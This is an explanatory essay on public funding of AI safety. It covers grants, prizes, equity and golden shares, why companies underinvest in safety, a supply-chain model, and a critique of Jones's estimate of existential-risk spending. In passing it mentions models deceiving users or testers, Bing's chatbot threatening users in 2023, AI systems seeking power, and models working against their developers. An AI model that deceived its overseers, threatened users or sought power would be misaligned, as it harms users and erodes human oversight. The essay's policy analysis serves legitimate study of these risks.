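# How governments can fund and shape transformative AI: research grants, public investment and equity stakes

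## The tools and the terms

Governments can shape the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by paying for research, supplying computing power, subsidising companies and buying shares in them. Private firms supply most of the money in the field. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, estimates that large American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure (chips, data centres and power) in 2025. There is reason to expect that private firms will spend too little on making the resulting systems safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, points out that companies have a weaker motive to prevent harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace.

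### Terms about AI

*Transformative AI* is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) gave this rough definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and added more detailed tests. Under one test, AI would qualify if it could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Transformative AI need not resemble a human mind, and AI that only sped up science could also qualify if it did so by enough.

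The term "transformative AI" remains vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Even those that invoke the industrial revolution leave it unclear what a "comparable" change would be. Economists have since used the term for something closer to a list of abilities. For a 2025 conference, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, asked their colleagues to assume millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually every field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. A government can use a forecast of transformative AI to justify a budget, but it would struggle to write the term into a contract because the effects that define it have not happened yet.

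Lawmakers therefore use things they can measure today. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, uses computing power as a stand-in for capability and sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations in training. This measure is imperfect because it does not count the computing a model does when it answers, and Bengio and colleagues note that letting a model compute for longer at that stage can also make it more capable.

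*Safety research* is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It covers alignment (getting a system to act as people intend), evaluation (testing what it can do and how it tends to behave), interpretability (finding out how it arrives at its outputs) and security (protecting it against theft and sabotage). For example, a safety research team might look inside a model for signs that it is deceiving its user. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that researchers could not yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, nor explain why a system produces a particular output.

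### Terms from economics

One hypothetical project can illustrate most of the economic terms. A developer spends $10 million on a test of whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, then publishes the test.

The published test is a *public good*, something that many can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who did not pay for it. Suppose the test costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to the developer and $20 million to everyone else, including rivals. The $20 million is the *spillover*, the part of a research result's value that goes to people other than those who paid for it. A developer that considered only its own finances would not fund the test, even though its total value of $24 million exceeds its cost.

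An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A spillover is a beneficial externality of research, but "externality" more often refers to harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets people make sexual images of someone without her consent. The product's price does not include the harm to her.

*Additionality* is the extent to which public money causes work that would not otherwise have happened. If the developer had already decided to build its weapons test, a $10 million government grant for it would have an additionality of zero. *Crowding out* happens when public money replaces private spending, or raises wages and prices without adding research. If a state created ten research posts and filled them with people from companies' safety teams at higher salaries, the public would pay more for the same amount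 of work, unless the researchers now published results that their former employers would have kept private.

Both are hard to measure, because nobody observes what a company would have done without the money. The company has the best idea, but its account may be biased because it wants the grant. Outsiders usually know little about the safety problems a developer met in training or the results of its internal tests, so they can't easily check what it tells them.

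### Eleven tools

A state can put its money or its ownership rights to work in at least these ways:

| Tool | What the state puts in | What it receives | What it can then influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money in advance for a proposed project | Research results, usually public; no share of profits | The topic, the choice of researchers, the terms of publication |
| Prize | Money that falls due only if someone reaches a stated goal | A solution, if anyone finds one | Which problem people attack, but not how |
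| Purchase commitment | A promise to buy a product that may not exist yet | The product, once it meets the specification | The specification |
| Matching fund | A set sum for each dollar that private donors give | More research per public dollar, if donors respond | How much others give; the topic, if the match has limits |
| Public compute | Computing power, or money to rent it | Research by people who could not otherwise afford it | Who can run large experiments, and for what purpose |
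| Government laboratory | Salaries, buildings, equipment | Results and a staff of experts of its own | The laboratory's whole agenda; companies only indirectly |
| Subsidy | Cash, tax credits or cheap loans for a company's activity | More of that activity; no ownership | The scale and place of the activity, and any conditions in the contract |
| Venture co-investment | Money for shares in a young company, beside private investors | Shares, with their gains and losses | Which start-ups get through their early years |
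| Passive equity stake | Money, or other support, in return for shares | A claim on profits and on the resale value; no active role | Very little |
| Voting stake | The same, for shares that carry votes | Profits, votes and sometimes board seats | Directors, executive pay and investment, in proportion to the votes |
| Golden share | Often no money, only an approval that the company needs | A veto over listed decisions; no profits | Those decisions alone |

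These tools differ in who bears the risk of failure. With a grant, the state pays even if the project yields nothing. With a prize or a purchase commitment, researchers and their backers carry the loss. This arrangement suits problems whose solutions are easy to recognise, but it discourages people who cannot afford to work unpaid.

In *Evaluating a new tool*, an essay on American industrial policy, Datta explains that a government that makes a loan gets back the principal and interest at best, and loses everything at worst. One remedy is a *warrant*, a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. The US government attached warrants to its rescue loan for the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, and made about $300 million on them after the company recovered. A warrant can also act as a deterrent. When the US government bought nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it also obtained the right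 to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority control of its factories, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to the power it brings. The Intel purchase made the US government the company's largest shareholder but gave it no board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). In U.S. Steel, the government holds a golden share with no economic ownership, yet it can veto a cut in planned investment or a relocation of jobs. A golden share in a frontier AI developer could in principle require government consent for the release of a new model. But a veto can only block decisions, so it would not make the company hire safety researchers.

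### Three aims

Advocates of public money for AI have at least three goals. One is to produce safety knowledge, such as better tests, better training methods and a better understanding of what goes on inside a model. Another is to change how companies behave, for example by getting them to test models longer before release. A third is to share the profits from AI so that they do not go only to founders and investors.

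A passive stake can share AI profits with the public without giving the state control over safety or advancing safety research. Suppose a state holds 5% of a frontier developer worth $850 billion, in shares without votes, which is roughly the holding OpenAI was discussing with the US government in 2026. If the company's value rises by a tenth, the public's shares gain $4.25 billion. The shares still give the state no means to prevent the company from cutting a month of safety testing to get ahead of a rival, and the gain doesn't itself advance research on making models safe. The state could sell some shares to fund that research, but that would be a separate decision, and it could have funded the same research from taxes.

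Some supporters of public stakes deliberately accept this limit. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, wants any government stake to be held in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes, and safety rules to come from general laws rather than shareholder pressure. He worries that a state with real control would use it to steer models' outputs or to protect its own company from competitors.

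The aims can also conflict. Intel's chip design business is profitable, but the US government was mainly interested in its factories, which lost more than $10 billion in 2025. The value of the government's shares depends mostly on the design business. Datta observes that if a decision would help one side of the company at the expense of the other, officials must choose between protecting the taxpayer's investment and supporting the factories, which was the reason for investing. A state that owned part of an AI developer could face the same kind of choice over a safety measure that delayed a profitable product.

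Publicly funded research can also influence company behaviour by lowering what researchers call the *safety tax*, the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safe. For example, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content need additional computing power. If research makes these filters cheaper to run, more companies may adopt them without being required to. The effect is indirect, though, and developers may not use even a very good discovery if it raises their costs.

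### How spending and ownership differ from regulation

A regulator sets requirements for every company in some class and can punish those that refuse to comply. A funder offers money on terms that bind only those who accept it. An owner influences a single company through whatever rights its shares carry. Regulation can therefore bind unwilling companies, which money alone cannot do. However, regulation cannot make anyone discover a better safety test, though it can require companies to run an existing one.

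Governments can combine funding with regulation. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for frontier developers and, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, also creates a consortium to build a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. Governments can also use their regulatory powers to obtain shares or revenue. The US government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition for approving a Japanese company's takeover, and the chip designers Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to share revenue with the government in return for permission to export. Such deals create a conflict of interest, since the state may then profit from a company it is supposed to regulate.

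### Why the question has come up now

Governments have long funded technology, but taking ownership stakes in return is newer, at least in the United States. For decades, American governments relied on grants and tax incentives and generally avoided owning shares in private firms, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. That changed in 2025. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* counted $10 billion in federal money committed in exchange for shares, most of it for Intel. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that the government often took its stake in return for funds that had originally carried no ownership conditions.

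Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, privately pitched a government stake to officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in June 2026 for large public shareholdings in AI firms, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump also took up the idea, with profit in mind. After introducing his bill, Sanders urged Congress in a Senate speech to act immediately on AI, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*.

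According to Kalash, other governments, from India to the Gulf, are putting public money into AI so that their economies, armed forces and public services do not depend entirely on private or foreign systems. Companies also have reason to welcome a public shareholder, since a small stake may give them legitimacy with a suspicious public and may cost them less than hostile regulation. Much of this argument is about wealth and national independence, and a country could gain both without any increase in safety research.

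## Why companies underinvest in some kinds of safety

The economic case for public funding depends on the claim that companies will do too little safety work on their own. This is probably false for some safety work. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so developers have a strong reason to fix the problem. The claim is more plausible for work whose benefits go to people the developer cannot charge.

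### Research that rivals can use

Economists, including Richard Nelson in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), first made the argument about spillovers for science in general. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow gave three reasons to expect a free market to produce too little research. Research is risky, the company that does it can keep only part of the value, and a discovery costs the same whether one company uses it or a hundred do. He expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research.

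All of this applies to the search for a way to detect when a model is lying, for example. The search may fail. If it succeeds, rivals can read the paper or hire the researchers, and the method may work on their models too. The developer could keep the method secret, but Arrow pointed out that the more fully a company captures the value of its knowledge, the less others use it. Keeping a safety method secret leaves rivals' models more dangerous than they need to be, whereas keeping most other inventions secret means that some people go without a better product.

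Some safety research is much less exposed to this problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates exploratory research from small improvements to established techniques. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training then favours the kind they rated highly. Companies have refined it extensively. Trout suspects a shortage of exploratory work, such as attempts to build systems whose safety one could prove. (Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, so the diagnosis suits the remedy.)

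Tassey (2005) complained in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* that economists define underinvestment poorly and seldom measure it. Companies might spend too little on research in total, or they might spend enough but on the wrong mix. For AI safety, the claim that companies fund the wrong mix is easier to support, because developers plainly spend money on safety.

### How much of a public good is enough

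The standard rule for the right amount of a public good comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1954. With an ordinary good such as bread, each buyer stops when another loaf is worth no more to them than its price. But many people benefit at once from the same public good, so the rule adds their benefits together. Supply is efficient when:

*benefit of one more unit to person 1 + benefit to person 2 + … + benefit to person n = cost of one more unit*

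A company that cares only about profit stops funding safety research when another dollar of spending would bring the company itself only $1 of benefit. Suppose a developer receives 8 cents of every dollar of benefit from its safety research. It will stop when another dollar of research would bring society $12.50, because 8% of $12.50 is $1. Society would do best if the research continued until another dollar brought only $1 of total benefit.

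The same reasoning works for a project that someone must do whole or not at all. Imagine a $100 million project to develop a method for catching deceptive models. It would cut the expected losses from AI accidents (their size multiplied by their probability) by $400 million. Of this, $32 million would go to the developer, $88 million to its rivals and $280 million to everyone else. Whether the project goes ahead depends on who decides:

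| Who decides | Benefit that counts | If the project costs $100 million | If it costs $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $32 million | Declines | Declines |
| A consortium of all developers | $120 million | Pays | Declines |
| A state | $400 million | Pays | Pays |

The state must contribute at least $68 million for a lone developer to do the $100 million project. That is the cost minus the developer's own gain, so at that amount the company only breaks even. If the developers formed a consortium, they would need no public money. If the project cost $200 million, the consortium would need at least $80 million. A state might therefore save money by helping companies cooperate before it offers them grants. If it pays $68 million for a project that a consortium was about to fund, it only replaces private money with public money.

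Whether the consortium forms depends partly on the number of rivals. If there are four, each gaining $22 million, and one refuses to join, the others gain only $98 million between them. That is less than the cost, so the project does not go ahead. Each rival therefore has a good reason to join. With eight rivals gaining $11 million each, the remaining members would still gain $109 million if one stayed out, which is more than the cost. Each rival could then stay out and hope that the others pay, but if several do so, nobody gets the method.

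The nuclear industry shows that such cooperation is possible. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. As Trout recounts, they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, conduct research and spread good practice, and this became an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But they acted only after an accident, and the government's power to revoke licences backed the institute. AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Trout considers far from comparable.

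Governments face a problem similar to the developer's, because research also benefits people in other countries. If people abroad received more than $200 million of the $400 million benefit, a government that counted only the benefit to its own residents would also turn down the $200 million project.

### Outsiders, and buyers who cannot judge safety

The $280 million for "everyone else" covers both the developer's customers and people who never dealt with the developer. Customers can reward the developer for safety by paying more or staying longer, but the others can't. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of faulty car brakes, which also endanger pedestrians and other drivers.

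Allowing outsiders to sue for their losses could give developers a reason to fund safety research. If the law made the developer in the example pay for $68 million or more of the losses that now fall on others, the project would be worth at least $100 million to it and would no longer need a subsidy. Liability can therefore lead to the same research as a grant without using taxpayers' money.

Liability has gaps, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes it as uncertain whether existing law can handle harm from AI. Victims may struggle to trace an injury to a design choice, especially when companies do not publish how they manage risk. Responsibility may also be divided among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it and the person who used it. And no company can pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion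 of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the loss.

Customers will pay extra only for safety they can recognise. Suppose a safer model costs $5 more per user to provide, and users would gladly pay $10 more for it. If they can't tell it from the less safe model, they won't pay more, and the careful developer is $5 worse off per user. Askell and colleagues expected this to be a serious problem because neural networks' decisions are so hard to explain. Trout is less worried about ordinary consumers, who can consult reviews and published error rates, than about businesses that build a model deep into their operations and cannot foresee the effects.

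Companies have even less incentive to invest because the harm may be years away, while a less cautious rival could win customers during the extra months of testing.

There is little direct evidence on how much this matters in AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking". It based its concern on theory and on other industries, including early commercial aviation, where some airlines cut corners on safety when their profit margins were thin. It also noted that companies have a reason to be careful, since releasing risky models may lose them their users' trust. The 2026 edition is similarly cautious, saying that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce harms to third parties. Neither edition estimates the size of the shortfall.

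### A model of the AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly.

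Events run in a fixed order. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's accident costs, for each unit it sells, are

*b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

where *n* is the amount of safety data the provider has used and *k* the amount the firm has added. The exponent *ρ* is less than 1 because the provider's general-purpose data fits a firm's needs less well than the firm's own. The number *b* sets how costly accidents are, and *β* how quickly more data reduces them.

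A safer model saves the firms money, but the provider gains only what it can bargain for through its fees, and it bears the whole cost of its own safety training. It may therefore do less safety training than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. Suppose *ρ* is one half, and the provider charges a flat subscription and can bargain for half of the gains. If the firms also do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider will use only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they bargain one at a time, and the fees are settled after the provider has chosen how much safety data to use.

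Moving legal liability from the firms to the provider does not fix this, because the provider raises its fees to cover the liability and everyone invests as before.

Competition among the firms pushes the other way, towards more investment in safety. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from other agencies. Part of its gain comes at their expense, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. When Tsoy also counts the benefits that consumers get from the products, the firms invest more than is best for society only if there are enough of them selling similar enough products. On a similarity scale where 0 means unrelated products and 1 means identical ones, this takes at least eight firms at 0.5, or three at 0.8. Stronger competition can also reduce total safety investment, because it lowers the firms' profits.

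For a government, the most useful result is that subsidising the provider's safety work can crowd out the firms' own. While the firms are still adding their own safety training, they cut it by as much as the provider adds, so the total stays the same. A modest subsidy to the provider would then buy no additional safety, and the state would have to subsidise the firms instead. Once the provider does so much that the firms have stopped, a subsidy to the provider raises the total.

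Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer with more training data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The analysis also assumes that the firms are alike and that the technology will not drive any of them out of business. The main measure of welfare omits direct harm to consumers from accidents. When Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix, the best level of safety spending can rise or fall, because safer products sell more and greater use creates more chances for accidents.

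The model is therefore useful for understanding cases like the travel agency's chatbot. It is much less useful for predicting whether a developer will pay to find out if its AI could help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the potential victims are not customers of anyone in the supply chain.

### The case that markets already supply safety

Spillovers do not stop companies from doing research. American companies spend about $463 billion a year on research and development, against $138 billion from the public sector, according to *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A company needs only enough of the benefit to cover its costs. (The post still concludes that total research spending is far below the best level.)

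AI developers can often capture enough of the benefit of safety research to make it worth funding. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, concerned making better use of human feedback. Researchers first developed training on human feedback for safety, and it turned out to make chatbots far more helpful. Another 13% concerned robustness, which is reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations or under attack. Companies would struggle to sell AI for surgery or driving without it. Trout similarly argues that a company that stopped its chatbots from making false statements would have a large commercial advantage.

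The 80 papers also don't fit a simple spillover theory, because the companies gave away results that their rivals could use. Almost a quarter of the papers were on interpretability, which has few immediate commercial uses. Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive work of this kind helps a company recruit, and that Anthropic, which published most of it, may simply care about the subject. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, likewise warned that treating companies as pure profit-seekers gives a worst case, since many of the people who run them do not want to cause a disaster.

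Reputation and the law also give companies reasons to invest in safety. Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2023 when its Bing chatbot threatened users, which Delaney and colleagues cite as a reason for companies to value robustness. Being first to market is not always best either, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, as Askell and colleagues note. A bad enough accident could end a company, and fear of that might make its owners more careful than the law requires.

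How strong that fear is depends on what else threatens the company. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms can fail because of an accident or poor profits. Firms may take more care than is efficient when accidents are the main threat, but they take less than is efficient when the main threat is poor profits. For a start-up that is losing money quickly, falling behind its competitors is usually the more pressing danger.

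This argument is convincing for everyday failures, which happen often enough for customers to notice and companies to learn from, but much weaker for rare catastrophes. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer of them chose the strongest answer, "much more", when the examples of such research included everyday problems like biased decisions. Trout infers that catastrophic risks are more neglected than everyday ones. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since the survey measured opinions, not spending. The count of papers is also imperfect evidence, because it ends in mid-2024, leaves out unpublished work, and gives a paper on a minor improvement the same weight as one on a breakthrough.

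### Whether governments would do better

Arrow compared the market with an ideal. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz objected that this proves little, because the real alternative to an imperfect market is an imperfect government. Public choice theory, which studies voters, politicians and officials as people with their own interests, gives reasons to expect government to fail too.

Some of these reasons are similar to the ones that apply to companies. Politicians face election every few years and get little credit for accidents that don't happen, so they too have little to gain from preventing a harm that is diffuse or far off. The people who would benefit from safety research are scattered and mostly unaware of it, while the companies and universities that would receive the money are organised and can lobby. Officials would also depend on applicants for information. In the example above,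 the estimate of $400 million would probably come from someone who wanted the $68 million.

The objection is serious, but its strength depends on how much the good projects are worth relative to their cost. Suppose the state pays the full $100 million for each project, and each yields either the promised $400 million or nothing. The state then breaks even if one project in four succeeds. If each project costs $200 million, one in two must succeed. A funder that is fairly bad at picking projects could still do good with the cheaper ones, though the economic cost of raising taxes and the private work that public money displaces reduce the margin.

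The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public research funding but finds that the evidence supports the general presumption that too little research would be done without government help. Scientists have a stake in that conclusion. The finding also covers research as a whole, so it doesn't show that a particular government could pick good AI safety projects.

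### Which safety work the market leaves out

Delaney and colleagues judged each type of research by what it would do for a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Their analysis, together with Trout's distinction between customers and outsiders, suggests roughly this order:

| Safety work | Private incentive | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions; fewer false or offensive answers | Strong | Customers notice and pay |
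| Reliability in unfamiliar situations | Strong | It opens up high-stakes markets such as medicine |
| Interpretability | Moderate | It helps with recruitment and perhaps regulation; commercial uses come slowly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Mixed | Regulators and the public want tests, but a company gains from tests that are easy to pass |
| Preventing an accident that would discredit the whole industry | Weak for one company, stronger for a consortium | Rivals share the benefit |
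| Curbing a system's tendency to seek power | Weak | It may make the system less useful for complex tasks |
| Safety when many AI systems interact; new designs that are safe from the start; deliberately misbehaving models for testing safety methods | Weak | The payoff is distant or goes mostly to others |

Delaney and colleagues singled out the subjects in the last row, which together accounted for 3 of the 80 papers, as likely to progress slowly without outside money. They also considered whether companies' incentives to work on a subject were likely to grow, which is why they left out controlling models that might be working against their developers, even though they found no company papers on it.

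A government that wanted to fund only the lower rows of the table would have trouble deciding which projects qualify. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, respondents often said that safety work is hard to tell apart from capabilities work, and that companies could exploit the confusion. A developer could truthfully describe a project to make its chatbot follow instructions better as safety research. A grant for that project would fund little or no work that the developer wouldn't have done anyway.

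## How much public spending the risk would justify

The argument that companies underinvest in safety does not give the size of the shortfall. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimated what it would be worth paying to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. He concluded that even Americans who cared nothing for future generations should want to spend far more than anyone spends now. That may well be right, but the model behind his headline figures seems to leave out most of the cost. (Jones was a Stanford economist at the time. He has since left academia for an AI company, according to Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*.)

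### The short version

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Jones applies the same price to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. Each person should then be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to remove the risk. That is more than a year of American GDP (gross domestic product, the economy's total output) per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

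Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States, faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, gave up nearly 4% of GDP. The comparison shows only that people have accepted large costs to avoid a threat of this kind. Jones doesn't claim that the United States gave up the right amount.

The $100,000 is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. A budget also depends on how far spending can reduce the risk, and at what price.

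### From a risk to a budget

In Jones's model, people live through a dangerous period of *T* years. Each year they spend a share *s* of GDP on reducing the risk and consume the rest. At the end of the period, either AI kills everyone or the danger passes. The probability of extinction is

*δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(s × T)]*

with these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
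|---|---|---|---|
| *δ* | Risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| *φ* | Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| *ξ* | Share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| *T* | Length of the dangerous period | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| | Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |

In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%. Each extra dollar reduces the risk a little less than the one before, while each further cut in consumption does a little more harm. The best budget is the one at which the benefit of the last dollar spent equals the harm from giving up a dollar of consumption.

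In Jones's baseline, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Counting the welfare of one future generation, equal in size to today's population, raised the baseline budget to 29.5% of GDP.

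Jones's formula still gives a best budget of 8.3% of GDP if the risk is halved, and 7.2% if spending is less effective (*ξ* of 20% instead of 50%). But these two moderate changes together reduce the best budget to zero, because the first dollar spent would then bring less than a dollar of benefit.

In Jones's approximate version of this test, spending is worthwhile if *ξ × T × W* is greater than 1, where *W* is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, *W* is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

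### Ten years of benefits, one year of costs

The test includes *T* because ten years of spending lower the risk about ten times as much as one year does. But ten years also cost ten times as much, and the formula appears to count only one year's cost.

In the baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. By the logic of the short version, nobody should agree to that spending.

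If the cost covers all ten years, the baseline score falls from 3 to 0.3 and the best budget is zero. The correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so it is easy to rerun the model:

| Assumptions | Best budget, Jones's formula | Best budget with ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| Half the risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| Less effective spending | 7.2% | 0 |
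| Half the risk and less effective spending | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline plus one future generation | 29.5% | about 5% |
| 5% risk | about 33% | 8.3% |
| 5% risk and less effective spending | about 40% | 0 |

Most of the 10 million simulations would also give a result of zero. Jones repeated the original results in slides from August 2025, and Gilson (2026) reported them in an article based on an interview with him.

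With the full cost included, the model supports spending 1% of GDP if the risk is at least about 2.6% and the spending reduces it as effectively as the baseline assumes. A 1% risk would not justify that much. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was higher, at 5% or 10% depending on the question. Lashkari notes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that critics have objected to how the survey framed its questions.

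### What a dollar would have to achieve

A corrected result of zero reflects a guess about effectiveness, so it doesn't mean that nobody should fund safety research. Jones set the curve by asking how much spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk, and at the start of the curve each $1 billion lowers it by only about 0.00001 percentage points. A small budget spent on the most promising projects might reduce the risk far more per dollar.

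The question can be turned round to ask how much a given budget would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost. There are about 340 million Americans, so at $100,000 each, removing one percentage point of risk is worth $34 trillion. The break-even points are then:

| Budget per year, for ten years | Fall in risk needed | A 1% risk would have to become |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.9997% |
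| $10 billion | 0.003 | 0.997% |
| $100 billion | 0.03 | 0.97% |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | 0.09 | 0.91% |

Jones has called spending $100 billion straightforward to justify. That is true for anyone who believes that $1 trillion of safety work over a decade would cut a 1% risk by a thirtieth. Spending $1 billion a year would need to reduce the risk by so little that it is hard to argue against, unless the money does nothing or makes matters worse.

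Some people in the field think that work meant to reduce the risk can increase it. In a forum discussion of Jones's paper, titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), one commenter observed that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse others with the same aim of having increased it. Experiments can't settle the dispute. Researchers can measure whether a new method makes a model deceive its testers less often, but they have to judge how much that lowers the chance of extinction.

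Effectiveness is therefore the weakest part of the calculation. The other inputs affect the result just as much, but regulators have long experience of valuing lives, and there are at least surveys about the risk.

Other economic studies point in the same direction as Jones's but leave this unresolved. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that even when the risk is around 1%, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid it. This is again an estimate of what eliminating the risk would be worth, and there is no known way to eliminate it for that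 amount.

### Whether extinction has the same price as a car accident

The $10 million figure comes from decisions about things like road and air safety. Applying it to extinction means, among other things, extrapolating from tiny risks to a large one. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death may be unable to raise $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance. Jones's model allows for this by making each further cut in consumption more painful.

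The other step is to treat the end of humanity as the sum of 340 million separate American deaths. Many people would say that extinction is worse than that, because it also prevents every future life, but governments have acted as if it mattered less. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) roughly estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion on asteroid defense to halve the risk of an impact that would devastate the country, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, which allows for people having fewer years left to live by the time the danger arrives. With lives at a tenth of his value, even Jones's original formula gives a best budget of zero.

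The asteroid figure is what Congress was willing to pay, which may have been too little. Chevalier suggests that voters struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that the risk from AI is even harder to judge because nobody knows its probability. In a 2023 poll she cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority, so public indifference does not explain the low spending.

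Lashkari raises a different difficulty. Mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power caused by AI could be catastrophic without killing anyone, and a value per life saved does not capture that harm.

### What the world actually spends

The best data are on philanthropy. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the major donors and funds, and its entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many entries are guesses, and the bulletin counts some money twice when one fund gives to another.

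Estimates of safety spending depend heavily on what counts as safety work. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a forum post with a funding model, puts "strict" AI safety funding at only $220 million in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, promised to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, but this includes medical research and community programmes (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). Manifund expects $250 million of it to go to AI safety. By November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of those grants.

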